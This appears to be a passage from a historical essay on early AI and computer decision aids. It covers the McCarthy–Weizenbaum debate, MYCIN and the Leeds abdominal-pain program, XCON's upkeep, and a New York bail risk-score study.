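*Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1986) gives two reasons why the program failed as a general solver. Most problems don't consist of turning one expression into another by permitted rules, and most of the knowledge people use to solve problems is hard to write as such rules. The nursery-school errand illustrates both. The father knows that shops close, that a neighbour might drive the boy instead, and that missing a day of nursery school is no disaster. Somebody would have to put all this into symbols before the program could start, and the program couldn't use anything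 that person left out. McCarthy still credits it as the first system to separate the handling of goals and subgoals from any particular subject.

### The Advice Taker

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), McCarthy proposed giving a program facts rather than operations. A user would tell the program, called the Advice Taker, in logical sentences that he was at his desk at home, that his car was also at home, that the airport was in the same county, and that he could walk around his home and drive around the county. If he then said he wanted to be at the airport, the program would deduce that he should walk to the car and drive. To change the program's behaviour, he would tell it something new instead of rewriting it.

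The attraction was that a fact, unlike a rule for one task, has many uses. As McCarthy points out, someone who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use this to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain a noise or a silence. Few people tried to build such a program in the years that followed. The main attempt was Fischer Black's 1964 Harvard thesis. McCarthy held back because he first wanted to learn how to express common sense in logic, and he was still working on that in 1986.

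One obstacle closely resembles Meehl's broken leg. Suppose someone tells a program that birds can fly. Penguins can't, and neither can dead birds or birds with their feet set in concrete, and a critic can always invent another exception. In the late 1970s, researchers found a formal way to say that a bird can fly unless the known facts imply that it is abnormal in some way. A program could then withdraw its conclusion when it learned about the concrete, but only if it also knew that concrete keeps birds on the ground.

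To spot broken legs for itself, a machine would need something like a person's vast stock of such knowledge, and in 1986 McCarthy considered the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever". (General-purpose models later acquired much of this knowledge from text, without anyone writing it out as logic.)

### Lighthill's review

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of AI by James Lighthill, a distinguished hydrodynamicist who was new to the field. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain. He placed building robots between these two, and thought it was worthwhile only if it contributed to one of them. He found the results disappointing by that standard, and British support for the field shrank afterwards.

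In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out the field's main scientific purpose, which was to learn how information and problem solving are structured, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. For example, a chess player has to look ahead whether it is "made of neurons or transistors".

They also disagreed about particular results. Lighthill observed that ordinary engineering had produced better automatic landing systems for aircraft than AI had. McCarthy answered that those systems relied on radio signals giving the aircraft's exact position and on a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. A machine landing on an unknown dirt strip would have to find the strip, tell it apart from a road and avoid any cows. Both men were right. The landing system was reliable partly because people kept its surroundings simple, so its record was no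 reason to trust it on a dirt strip.

Lighthill also complained that chess programs had only reached the level of an experienced amateur. McCarthy had bet £250 that they would do better by 1978, and he lost. McCarthy admitted that the inventors of general methods such as the General Problem Solver had published predictions that failed. He also complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how it succeeded or why it failed in other cases. Such a demonstration shows that a program can succeed at least once, but a user who relies on it also needs to know how often and in which cases it fails.

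### Dreyfus and unspoken skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled people don't follow rules, even unconsciously. He thought they see what matters in a situation because they have human needs and a human body, so no list of rules and facts, however long, could reproduce their skill.

The nurses who spotted infections in newborn babies fit this account only in part, since researchers were able to write down signs the nurses had used. Dreyfus was less convincing when he made specific predictions. He had suggested that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that this was a routine engineering question on which philosophers had nothing to add. Engineers have since built robots that play ping-pong.

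In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) regarded the debate as history because the dream of building intelligence from programmed rules and facts was ending. His objection has much less force against learned models, because nobody has to put the skill into words for them. It also concerns what machines can do, so a machine that performed the skill well would refute it.

### Weizenbaum's argument

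Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different kind of objection. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the keyword to turn the sentence into a reply. The word "everybody", for instance, could produce a question about who in particular the user meant. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world.

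*The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes Weizenbaum saying he was surprised by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program. They trusted it with intimate matters although it understood nothing. Weizenbaum was appalled that some psychiatrists hoped better programs of this kind could treat patients.

He set out his case in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Its argument can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

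1. Deciding means working out an answer by rules, and a computer can do it.
2. Choosing takes judgement, which a person forms by living a human life.
3. A computer can't live a human life, so some human concerns will always be alien to it.
4. Some tasks, such as judging a defendant or treating a psychiatric patient, require choosing.
5. Therefore people ought not to give those tasks to computers, even when a computer would reach the right answer.

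Weizenbaum reserved the word "judgment" for people, but he did not deny that programs could judge in the broader sense, which includes drawing a conclusion about a defendant.

Weizenbaum's third premise concerns ability and is narrower than his critics often supposed. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he repeats that he sees no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He says its intelligence would be alien because it would learn from a different kind of experience.

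Weizenbaum concludes that it would be improper to let computers make certain decisions. In the central passage, which Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, he grants that a computer might make "correct" judicial or psychiatric decisions, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The same passage contains a weaker argument, that people shouldn't give computers tasks demanding wisdom because nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise. If somebody found out how, only the first objection would still apply.

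A machine's inability to understand people is not enough reason to avoid using it, since people use many tools that don't understand them. Weizenbaum gave several further reasons. He thought that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object, and that a culture that accepted such treatment would have a poorer idea of what a human being is. He compared the machine's "cure" to a lobotomy, which relieves some disorders but does terrible harm. He accepted that surgeons have to distance themselves from a patient in order to cut, provided that they never quite forget the person. In 1972 he had also warned that when a machine gives the answer, nobody is responsible for it or has grounds to challenge it. Lawmakers have since tried to address this concern by restricting fully automated decisions.

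### McCarthy's reply and the limits of testing

McCarthy circulated a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book in the spring of 1976 and published one in *Physics Today* in January 1977. Greenberger (1977), in *Book-review complaint*, protested that the magazine had let "the wolf tend the sheep", because the book attacks McCarthy's own research. According to Greenberger, McCarthy derided the book as moralistic and opposed to a rationalist view of the world. In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) wrote that Weizenbaum's complaints about analysing living things would rule out medicine if taken literally, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant them that way.

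In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) disputes the claim that a computer's understanding is alien because its experience differs from ours. He cites people who are both deaf and blind, who come to understand the world much as others do. The example shows that understanding can survive the loss of much ordinary experience. But deaf-blind people still have human bodies and families, so it doesn't show that a machine with neither could understand human life.

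On psychotherapy, McCarthy argued that a treatment that does terrible harm, such as a lobotomy that destroys essential parts of someone's personality, is not a cure. He thought it was premature to try to build a computer therapist, and he knew of no program he would support. But he saw nothing immoral in trying, as long as researchers tested the program for effectiveness and side effects as they would any other treatment. He also asked how a graduate student could tell whether a project was "obscene", Weizenbaum's word for some of this work. The question was fair, because Weizenbaum gave no procedure for deciding which tasks his principle covered.

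A clinical trial could show whether patients recover more often with a program than with a therapist, and researchers could follow the patients up to find out whether they had come to think of themselves as objects. But Weizenbaum had already granted that a program's verdict might be correct. He objected to the non-human grounds on which it was reached, and more evidence of accuracy couldn't show whether a correct verdict reached on such grounds is acceptable.

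Tests can, however, measure the consequences of acting on the objection. Weizenbaum's list included psychiatric judgements, and refusing on principle to use Goldberg's rule in place of the average psychologist would mean about eight more errors for every 100 patients. Someone might reasonably accept those errors, but the patients would bear the consequences. The argument also applies to much more than computers, since a clerk who adds up five test scores with a pencil isn't choosing in Weizenbaum's sense either.

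McCarthy was too confident that mistakes about machines would correct themselves. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), he writes that he has not yet heard of anyone trusting an expert system too much, and that any such error "will be rudely corrected". Correction is likely when a bridge falls down, but much less likely when the harm doesn't show up in the machine's record, as with the hypothetical radiotherapy model.

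Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, took a position between the two men. He thought the demand to treat everyone as a whole person was hard to apply, since an election rightly treats voters as anonymous. He also pointed out that the case against computers, taken to the extreme, would imply that the worst human decision-maker is better than the best possible program. But he agreed that managers and doctors had surrendered some of their responsibility to technology, and that programs too complex for anyone to understand made this worse. In his view, a competent user understands the basis of a program's conclusions and remains able and willing to override them. The program should be able to show its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. Buchanan was already helping to build such a program for doctors choosing antibiotics.

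## Expert systems in medicine and business, 1965 to 1994

MYCIN, the antibiotics program Buchanan was helping to build, followed the example of DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began in 1965. DENDRAL did a single job in chemistry and relied on a great deal of chemical knowledge, whereas the General Problem Solver used a method meant for any subject and had almost no knowledge of any particular one. DENDRAL's success persuaded many researchers that a program's usefulness depended more on the knowledge that specialists had put into it than on how cleverly it searched.

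DENDRAL was designed to work out the structure of molecules. A chemist who wants to identify a compound can put a sample in a mass spectrometer, which breaks the molecules into fragments and records their masses. The same atoms can join up in many ways, so knowing which atoms a molecule contains isn't enough to identify it. Twenty carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms, for example, can form 366,319 different structures. DENDRAL could list the possible structures, predict the fragments each would produce and compare the predictions with the measurements. Checking every structure on a 1960s computer would have taken too long, so chemists supplied rules for discarding most of them in advance.

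One rule concerned ketones, in which a carbon atom bound to an oxygen atom sits between two other carbon groups. The carbon and oxygen together weigh 28 units. A ketone tends to break on one side of this pair or the other, and either break can leave a fragment that contains the pair. These two fragments together weigh 28 more than the whole molecule because both include the pair. Butanone, for example, weighs 72 and yields fragments of 43 and 57, which add up to 100. When the measurements showed this pattern and a few other signs, the program considered only structures with a ketone group.

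Researchers came to call such programs expert systems. The formulas that had outperformed clinicians needed little from experts beyond which facts mattered and in which direction. Builders of expert systems assumed it was also worth copying the experts' exceptions and their estimates of how strongly each sign pointed to a conclusion.

### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

Edward Shortliffe began MYCIN in the early 1970s, while studying medicine and computer science at Stanford. The program advised doctors on blood infections and, later, on meningitis. Doctors often have to choose antibiotics for these illnesses before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, so MYCIN had to draw conclusions from partial evidence.

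Its knowledge took the form of several hundred if-then rules. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session about a 34-year-old man with meningitis. One of the rules in it has these conditions:

- The infection is meningitis, and it is bacterial.
- A stained sample of spinal fluid shows no organisms.
- The patient is more than 10 days old and has not had neurosurgery.
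- The patient caught the infection in hospital.

If all the rule's conditions hold, it gives evidence for several possible causes, including *E. coli* with a strength of 0.75 and *Klebsiella* with a strength of 0.5.

MYCIN worked through its rules from the conclusion to the evidence, a procedure called backward chaining. Its goal was to choose a treatment. The rule for doing so required a list of likely organisms, so the program looked for rules with conclusions about organisms. Those rules had conditions, such as the infection being bacterial, and the program looked for further rules that could settle each one. When no rule could settle a condition, it asked the doctor. All the other conditions of the rule above already held, so it asked whether the man had caught the infection in hospital.

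Instead of answering a question, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the reason for it. In the session, the program asked whether the man had serious burns, and the doctor typed "WHY". The program printed the rule it was trying to apply, under which burns are evidence for a bacterium called *Pseudomonas*. The doctor typed "WHY" again, and the program printed the rule one level up, which needed the likely organisms to choose the drugs. The doctor could also type "HOW" to see the basis for a conclusion. When the doctor asked how the program had established that the patient was more than 10 days old, it pointed to the doctor's earlier answer that he was 34.

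This largely met Buchanan's demand that a program show its reasoning from problem to solution. A doctor who disagreed with a recommendation could find the rule that produced it, along with the name of the specialist who wrote the rule and sometimes a reference to a medical journal. But the doctor couldn't use the program to check whether 0.75 was right, because that number was a specialist's estimate.

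### Certainty factors

Shortliffe and Buchanan called these numbers certainty factors. They run from −1, for a conclusion that is certainly false, to 1, for one that is certainly true, and 0 means that there is no evidence either way. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors a and b, the combined factor is

a + b(1 − a)

Two supporting factors of 0.4 and 0.6 therefore combine, in either order, to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.76. The first leaves 60% of the doubt in place, and the second removes 60% of that.

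A rule also adds less support when its conditions are uncertain. In the recorded session, MYCIN had concluded, with a certainty factor of 0.98, that the infection was bacterial. The rule about hospital infections therefore gave *E. coli* a factor of 0.98 × 0.75, or about 0.74, and another rule raised the total to 0.93.

Because a certainty factor isn't a probability, a factor of 0.76 doesn't imply that 76 of every 100 such patients have the organism, and nobody could check MYCIN's calibration by counting cases. The formula also treats every rule as separate evidence. If two rules with factors of 0.6 both depend on the same sign, the program arrives at 0.84 when the evidence justifies only 0.6. In 1986 the computer scientist David Heckerman showed that, for supporting evidence, the formula is equivalent to the standard probability rule for independent findings.

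The exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors usually made little difference, as with the weights in Dawes's formulas. When Stanford researchers rounded the factors to a few coarse steps, MYCIN's choice of drugs rarely changed.

### Ten cases of meningitis

MYCIN's developers had already asked specialists to judge its advice on blood infections. The results were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the specialists knew which advice came from a computer and disagreed with each other about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better test. A doctor who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, making sure to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and MYCIN each prescribed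 treatment from the same case summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the raters didn't know that a computer had written any of them. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own or was a reasonable alternative.

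| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the prescription (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
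| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The human scores show that MYCIN's 65% was close to the best anyone could get. Scores were this low because the evaluators disagreed so much. In one case, MYCIN and four evaluators chose penicillin, while the other four evaluators added a second drug and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable.

Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The best of the five received 50 acceptable ratings and MYCIN received 52. MYCIN's 80 ratings aren't 80 independent tests, since eight people judged the same ten prescriptions. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but that shows only that they weren't all equally good, and the student's low score may account for much of it. MYCIN's perfect record on treatable organisms is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A program that missed one in a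 quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of missing none in ten cases.

The test makes it unlikely that MYCIN was much worse than a specialist at this task, and the method was sound. The doctors who had treated the patients also never missed a treatable organism, but they did this by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, six of which needed at most one. MYCIN was more selective, which matters because extra antibiotics can poison the patient or encourage a second infection.

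### Where MYCIN's knowledge ended

All ten patients had meningitis, and somebody had already written up the relevant facts. In a hospital, somebody also has to recognise whether the program can deal with a patient's illness. McCarthy discussed this problem in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE* (1984). If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of diarrhoea and fluid loss long before then.

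MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but no representation of illness, death or the purpose of a treatment. It also couldn't compare one patient with another, so it would have been hard to make it learn from its results. McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some. For example, a doctor would know that a patient's diarrhoea needed treatment and would look outside MYCIN for how to treat it.

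The program handled some gaps in its knowledge more safely than others. Legionnaires' disease was understood only after MYCIN was finished, and a user who typed in the name of the new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". That is inconvenient, but the doctor knows to look elsewhere. The cholera advice is more dangerous because it looks like good advice. The meningitis test couldn't have exposed this kind of failure, since every case in it lay within the program's field. A user relying on a machine needs to know how accurate it is within its field and needs a way to recognise cases outside it.

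MYCIN never entered routine use. McCarthy asked specialists whether it made sense to sell the program to doctors. Some said yes, if someone kept it up to date with new tests, drugs and diseases. Others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments because it gave no warning when a case was beyond its limits. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising doctors would accept the program, whether it would help their patients, what it would cost and how it would affect doctors' legal position. It was also slow to use. In the recorded session, the doctor answered 43 numbered questions before seeing a recommendation.

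### The Leeds abdominal-pain program

At the University of Leeds, a team led by the surgeon Tim de Dombal built a program that was used on hospital wards to help diagnose sudden abdominal pain, a common emergency. An inflamed appendix can burst if a surgeon waits too long, but when surgeons operate too readily, many patients have surgery for pain that would have gone away by itself.

The Leeds program had no if-then rules. It took its numbers from recorded cases, which makes it closer to a statistical formula than to MYCIN. For each disease D and a patient's findings f₁ to fₙ, it applied Bayes' rule in a simple form:

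P(D | f₁ … fₙ) is proportional to P(D) × P(f₁ | D) × … × P(fₙ | D)

P(D) is how common the disease is among such patients, and P(f₁ | D) is how often people with the disease have the first finding. The program did this calculation for seven categories, including "non-specific" pain with no serious cause, and scaled the results to add up to 100%.

In the first large trial, 28% of the patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lower right abdomen is tender in 80% of people with appendicitis and 30% of those with non-specific pain, and that the pain has moved there from elsewhere in 60% and 15%, respectively. A patient with both findings scores 0.28 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.134 for appendicitis and 0.49 × 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.022 for non-specific pain. If those were the only two possibilities, the chance of appendicitis would be 86%. Like MYCIN's formula,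 the calculation assumes that findings are independent within each disease, so it gives related findings too much weight.

The trial ran for 11 months in 1971 and included 304 patients. A registrar (a surgeon in the middle of training) examined each patient, and the team entered the findings into the computer. The doctors didn't see the program's diagnoses. The program's most probable diagnosis matched the final one, which usually came from an operation, in 91.8% of cases. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6% of cases, and the registrars in 77%.

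The comparison favoured the doctors in several ways. The senior clinician often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The team also counted ten patients as errors by the program, although eight had conditions that weren't on its list and the doctors couldn't agree on what to enter for the other two.

The program also missed fewer cases of appendicitis and raised fewer false alarms. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases, while the senior clinicians recognised 75. It mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis in 6 patients, while the clinicians did so in 27. For appendicitis at Leeds, the program therefore did better however one weighs misses against false alarms.

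Collecting thousands of case records was slow, and several researchers thought experienced doctors could instead estimate how often each finding occurred. Hasman reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the Leeds team's program became significantly less accurate when it used such estimates. The formula was the same, so the doctors' estimates must have been worse than the recorded frequencies. This result was a problem for expert systems such as MYCIN, whose numbers all came from specialists' estimates.

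As the Leeds team extended the trial to 552 patients, the senior clinicians' own diagnoses improved markedly. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and unnecessary operations became much rarer. After the trial closed in August 1972, both rates drifted back towards their old levels. Taking part had apparently helped the doctors, perhaps because they recorded findings in a standard way and heard how their diagnoses had turned out.

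### The program in other hospitals

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of the program in eight British centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The trial compared a baseline period with a later one in which doctors had a standard form for recording findings and a small computer to analyse them. The first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the change and 65.3% after it. The share of inflamed appendices that burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, but chance could easily explain that difference.

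Part of the improvement in diagnosis came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. In the baseline period, the first doctor recorded none in 14% of cases, which counted as an error, and this fell to 2%. In four of the centres, Adams and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the form and the computer. Doctors who had only the paper form improved from 45.7% to 56.7%, and those who were also encouraged to use the computer reached 64.8%, so more than half of the gain came with the form alone.

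The program itself did much worse than it had at Leeds. Its most probable diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors entered, or just over 70% including those they had thought too obvious to enter. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, found even lower figures for similar programs at three Scottish hospitals.

| Setting | Patients | Program | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
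| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior clinician) |
| British centres, 1986 | 5,739 | 68.2% | 65.3% (first doctor, in all test-period cases) |
| Three Scottish hospitals, 1989 | 6,962 | 48% to 59%, or 56% to 62% after changes to the program | 65% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the doctors differed in seniority and the hospitals in their patients, but those differences are also part of the explanation. At Leeds, registrars had collected the findings, while most of the later users were more junior. Hasman adds that how common each disease is varies between hospitals, depending on which patients local doctors send to them. Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the frequencies fed into it describe the patients at hand. Doctors in different places also meant different things by the same words on the form. The Leeds team had dropped the items that its own doctors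 interpreted inconsistently, but doctors in other towns hadn't taken part in that exercise.

In a later review for Britain's National Health Service, *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) compared the published results for the Leeds program and other diagnostic aids. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The ratio was about eight times as high when researchers tested an aid where they had developed it as when they tested it elsewhere. For an aid with 90% sensitivity and specificity, an eightfold drop in the ratio is equivalent to both falling to about 76%. The ratio was also three times as high when developers tested their own aid as when outsiders did. Liu and colleagues examined these two effects separately,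 so they may overlap, but either is large enough to erase an aid's advantage over doctors. Hospitals had the same problem with machine-learning models decades after the Leeds program.

In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), his review of the research, Sutton complained of badly designed trials, selective reporting and false conclusions. He accepted that patients had done better where hospitals introduced the system, but he attributed much of the improvement to the forms and some to the feedback. He recommended that future work drop the computer and concentrate on the forms and feedback.

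A randomised trial from 1992, which Liu and colleagues reanalysed, largely supports him. It divided 40 doctors, who saw 5,193 patients, into four groups. Doctors with no aid admitted 42.8% of their patients to hospital. Those with the form admitted 38.2%, and those with the form and the computer admitted 38.5%, so the computer made no visible difference. Doctors who also attended monthly feedback meetings admitted 34.2%. The groups didn't differ clearly in burst appendices or unnecessary operations, though both were rare enough that the trial could have missed an effect. The trial may also understate what the program could do, because doctors with the form and the computer but no meetings had the program's output before making their diagnosis in just 39% of cases.

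A program that diagnoses no better than doctors can still help patients if using it makes the doctors examine them more carefully. But even a very accurate program does not help patients if nobody consults it.

### Five minutes per patient

Many doctors stopped consulting the Leeds program. According to Hasman, it took about five minutes per patient on a desktop computer, far too long for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. It would have added well over an hour to the working day. Liu and colleagues report that use at one hospital fell from 64% of cases to 10% as interest faded.

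Seven health districts in north-west England tried the system in 1987, but only two were still using it routinely after 12 months. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993) attributes this to three causes unrelated to the program's accuracy: a lack of support from senior doctors, negative attitudes among junior doctors and a shortage of clerical help.

Doctors may also skip a program because they feel sure of their own judgement. Hasman describes a test of another system, which gave advice on treating fractures. Before consulting it, the junior doctors were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. People who consult a machine only when in doubt will not consult it about mistakes they are confident in. Hasman concluded that such programs would be widely used only when they were part of the system in which doctors already recorded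 patients' data, so that nobody had to enter anything twice.

### INTERNIST-1 and the programs of 1994

In the early 1970s, Jack Myers, an internist at the University of Pittsburgh, and the computer scientist Harry Pople set out to overcome the problem of narrow scope with a program that covered all of internal medicine. Their program, INTERNIST-1, eventually contained more than 500 diseases. For each finding in each disease, Myers and his colleagues estimated how strongly the finding suggested the disease, on a scale from 0 to 5, and how often patients with the disease had it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The program gave each disease points for the patient's findings that the disease explained, and subtracted points for expected findings the patient lacked and for important findings left unexplained.

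In 1982 INTERNIST-1's developers tested the program on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 43 confirmed diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-1 found 25 of them. The doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the specialists who discussed the cases for the journal found 35. The developers concluded that the program wasn't reliable enough for clinical use. It sometimes assigned a finding to the wrong disease, and it reasoned poorly about how an illness develops over time or spreads from one part of the body to another.

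In 1994, Eta Berner and colleagues compared four commercial diagnostic programs, including QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1, on 105 hard cases that specialists had collected from their own experience. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the programs' lists in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. Most of the suggestions were irrelevant, and on average each program listed fewer than half of the diagnoses that the specialists thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the specialists hadn't thought of and considered relevant once they saw them.

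The study had no group of unaided doctors, so it can't show whether the programs were better or worse than a typical physician. It does suggest that the programs might give new ideas to doctors who could tell the useful suggestions from the rest, but would often mislead those who took the list on trust. Patients with rare diseases would gain most from doctors who could judge the suggestions, although these doctors also need the programs least.

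### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Some of the clearest successes were outside medicine. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its computers as sets of parts, and a single order could involve dozens of cabinets, circuit boards and cables that had to fit together. Technicians checked the orders by hand and often missed something. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program, later called XCON, that used if-then rules to complete an order and lay out its parts. The company began using it in 1980. By the mid-1980s, Digital estimated that XCON was saving the company as much as $40 million a year.

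XCON's situation was much easier than MYCIN's. Digital designed the parts itself, so it knew exactly what the program had to cover. If XCON left out a cable, somebody assembling the machine would notice, and the company could send one. McCarthy believed that misplaced trust in an expert system would soon be corrected, which was reasonable in XCON's case because its mistakes were visible, cheap and easy to trace to a rule.

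But Digital kept bringing out new products, and each one could make old rules wrong. XCON started with several hundred rules and had about 6,200 by 1987. Roughly half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week, and because the rules interacted, changing one could alter the effect of others. Digital had to keep a permanent team to update the rules and eventually reorganised the whole program to make it easier to maintain. A test of XCON's accuracy in one year would have been a poor guide to its accuracy the next, unless the team had kept up.

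Digital could afford the upkeep because it also received the savings. The specialists who worried about keeping MYCIN current had pointed out that medical knowledge changes too, but no hospital stood to save $40 million a year by employing a team to revise MYCIN's rules.

Businesses built many expert systems during the 1980s, and most didn't last. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. T. Grandon Gill, who studied business computing, followed up commercial systems from the early and middle 1980s and found that by 1992 only about a third were still in active use. Most of the others had done what their designers promised and had covered their costs. They fell out of use because users never accepted them, their builders left and nobody else could maintain them, or the company's priorities changed. By then many researchers had moved on to programs that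 could learn their rules from recorded cases. These were expected to replace the interviews with specialists, but someone still had to check whether the cases were out of date.

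## Risk scores in courts and public services, 2016 to 2026

Well before 2016, courts, hospitals and lenders were using programs that learned from recorded cases, but two events that year made automated decisions about people a public controversy. In May the news organisation ProPublica alleged that COMPAS, a score that many American courts used, was biased against Black defendants. In July the Australian government began a scheme that sent welfare recipients automated demands for money, much of which they didn't owe.

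A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date, or to have something happen to them. Burgess's count of how many of 21 factors favoured each parolee was already a risk score. For a learned score, a computer searches past cases to find how much weight to give each fact, and sometimes which combinations of facts matter.

### How a score is fitted

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues built a score for bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; final version 2018). Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the score predicts missed court dates.

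For each past defendant, the researchers had a set of facts x, such as age, current charge and criminal record, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the defendant missed a court date and 0 otherwise. Fitting the score means finding a function m(x) that turns the facts into a probability and keeps the average penalty on past cases low. The penalty for one case is

−[y log m(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − m(x))]

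The penalty is far larger for confident mistakes than for cautious ones. If the function gives a defendant a 90% chance of missing court, the penalty is 0.11 if he misses it and 2.30 if he turns up.

The function in this study adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed a court date before and then whether they are under 25. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' error. The researchers chose the number and depth of the trees by testing different versions on cases they had held back, then tested the best version on 110,938 further cases.

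A court can show a judge a defendant's risk as a probability, a grade from 1 to 10, or a label such as "high risk". Someone has to choose the cutoff for the label, which means weighing missed court dates against needless detention.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The New York records show whether released defendants missed court, but not whether jailed defendants would have missed it if released, so a score trained only on released defendants can misestimate the risk of the others. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo. If the records don't mention tattoos, the score is trained only on young defendants without them and underestimates the risk of those who have them.

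The same gap affects any comparison between the score and the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues complain that the older studies comparing formulas with experts largely ignored it. For instance, a parole board had chosen to release all 3,000 men in Burgess's study.

The researchers used two observations to get round the problem. First, court records show what released defendants did, so the effect of jailing them instead can be assessed without guessing how they would have behaved. Second, New York cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants within the same courthouse, month and day of the week.

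The researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 83% of defendants, and the next group jailed a share of defendants 6.6 percentage points larger. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the score had chosen the additional people to jail from among those the most lenient judges had released.

| Who picks the extra people to jail | Extra defendants jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
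|---|---|---|
| The second most lenient judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| The score, jailing as many people | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
| The score, aiming for the judges' result | 2.8 points | 9.9% |

The comparison is also evidence that judges misranked defendants by risk. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released missed a court date. Reluctance to jail people could explain those releases even if the judges knew the risk, but it doesn't explain whom the stricter judges detained. If they had ranked defendants correctly and only set a stricter cutoff, all the extra defendants they detained would have come from the riskiest 12%. Only a third did, and the rest came from all levels of risk below that.

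This method would mislead if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous people by signs missing from the records, because it would credit their skill to the score. To check, the researchers fitted a score only to people released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict how defendants released by stricter judges would behave. The predictions were about right, which they wouldn't have been if the lenient judges had that skill.

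### How large the gains might be

The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the score decides every case. This would cut missed court dates by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number of people in jail by about 42% with the same number of missed court dates. In the paper, "crime" is shorthand for missed court dates in New York, so newspaper reports that an algorithm could cut crime by a quarter were misleading. Rearrests would also fall, by 11%, although the score wasn't fitted to predict them.

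These figures are less certain than those in the table because the simulation releases people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers first assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. They then assumed the worst case, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The estimated reductions were still roughly 14% for missed court appearances and 19% for detention, or 58% and 44% of the original estimates.

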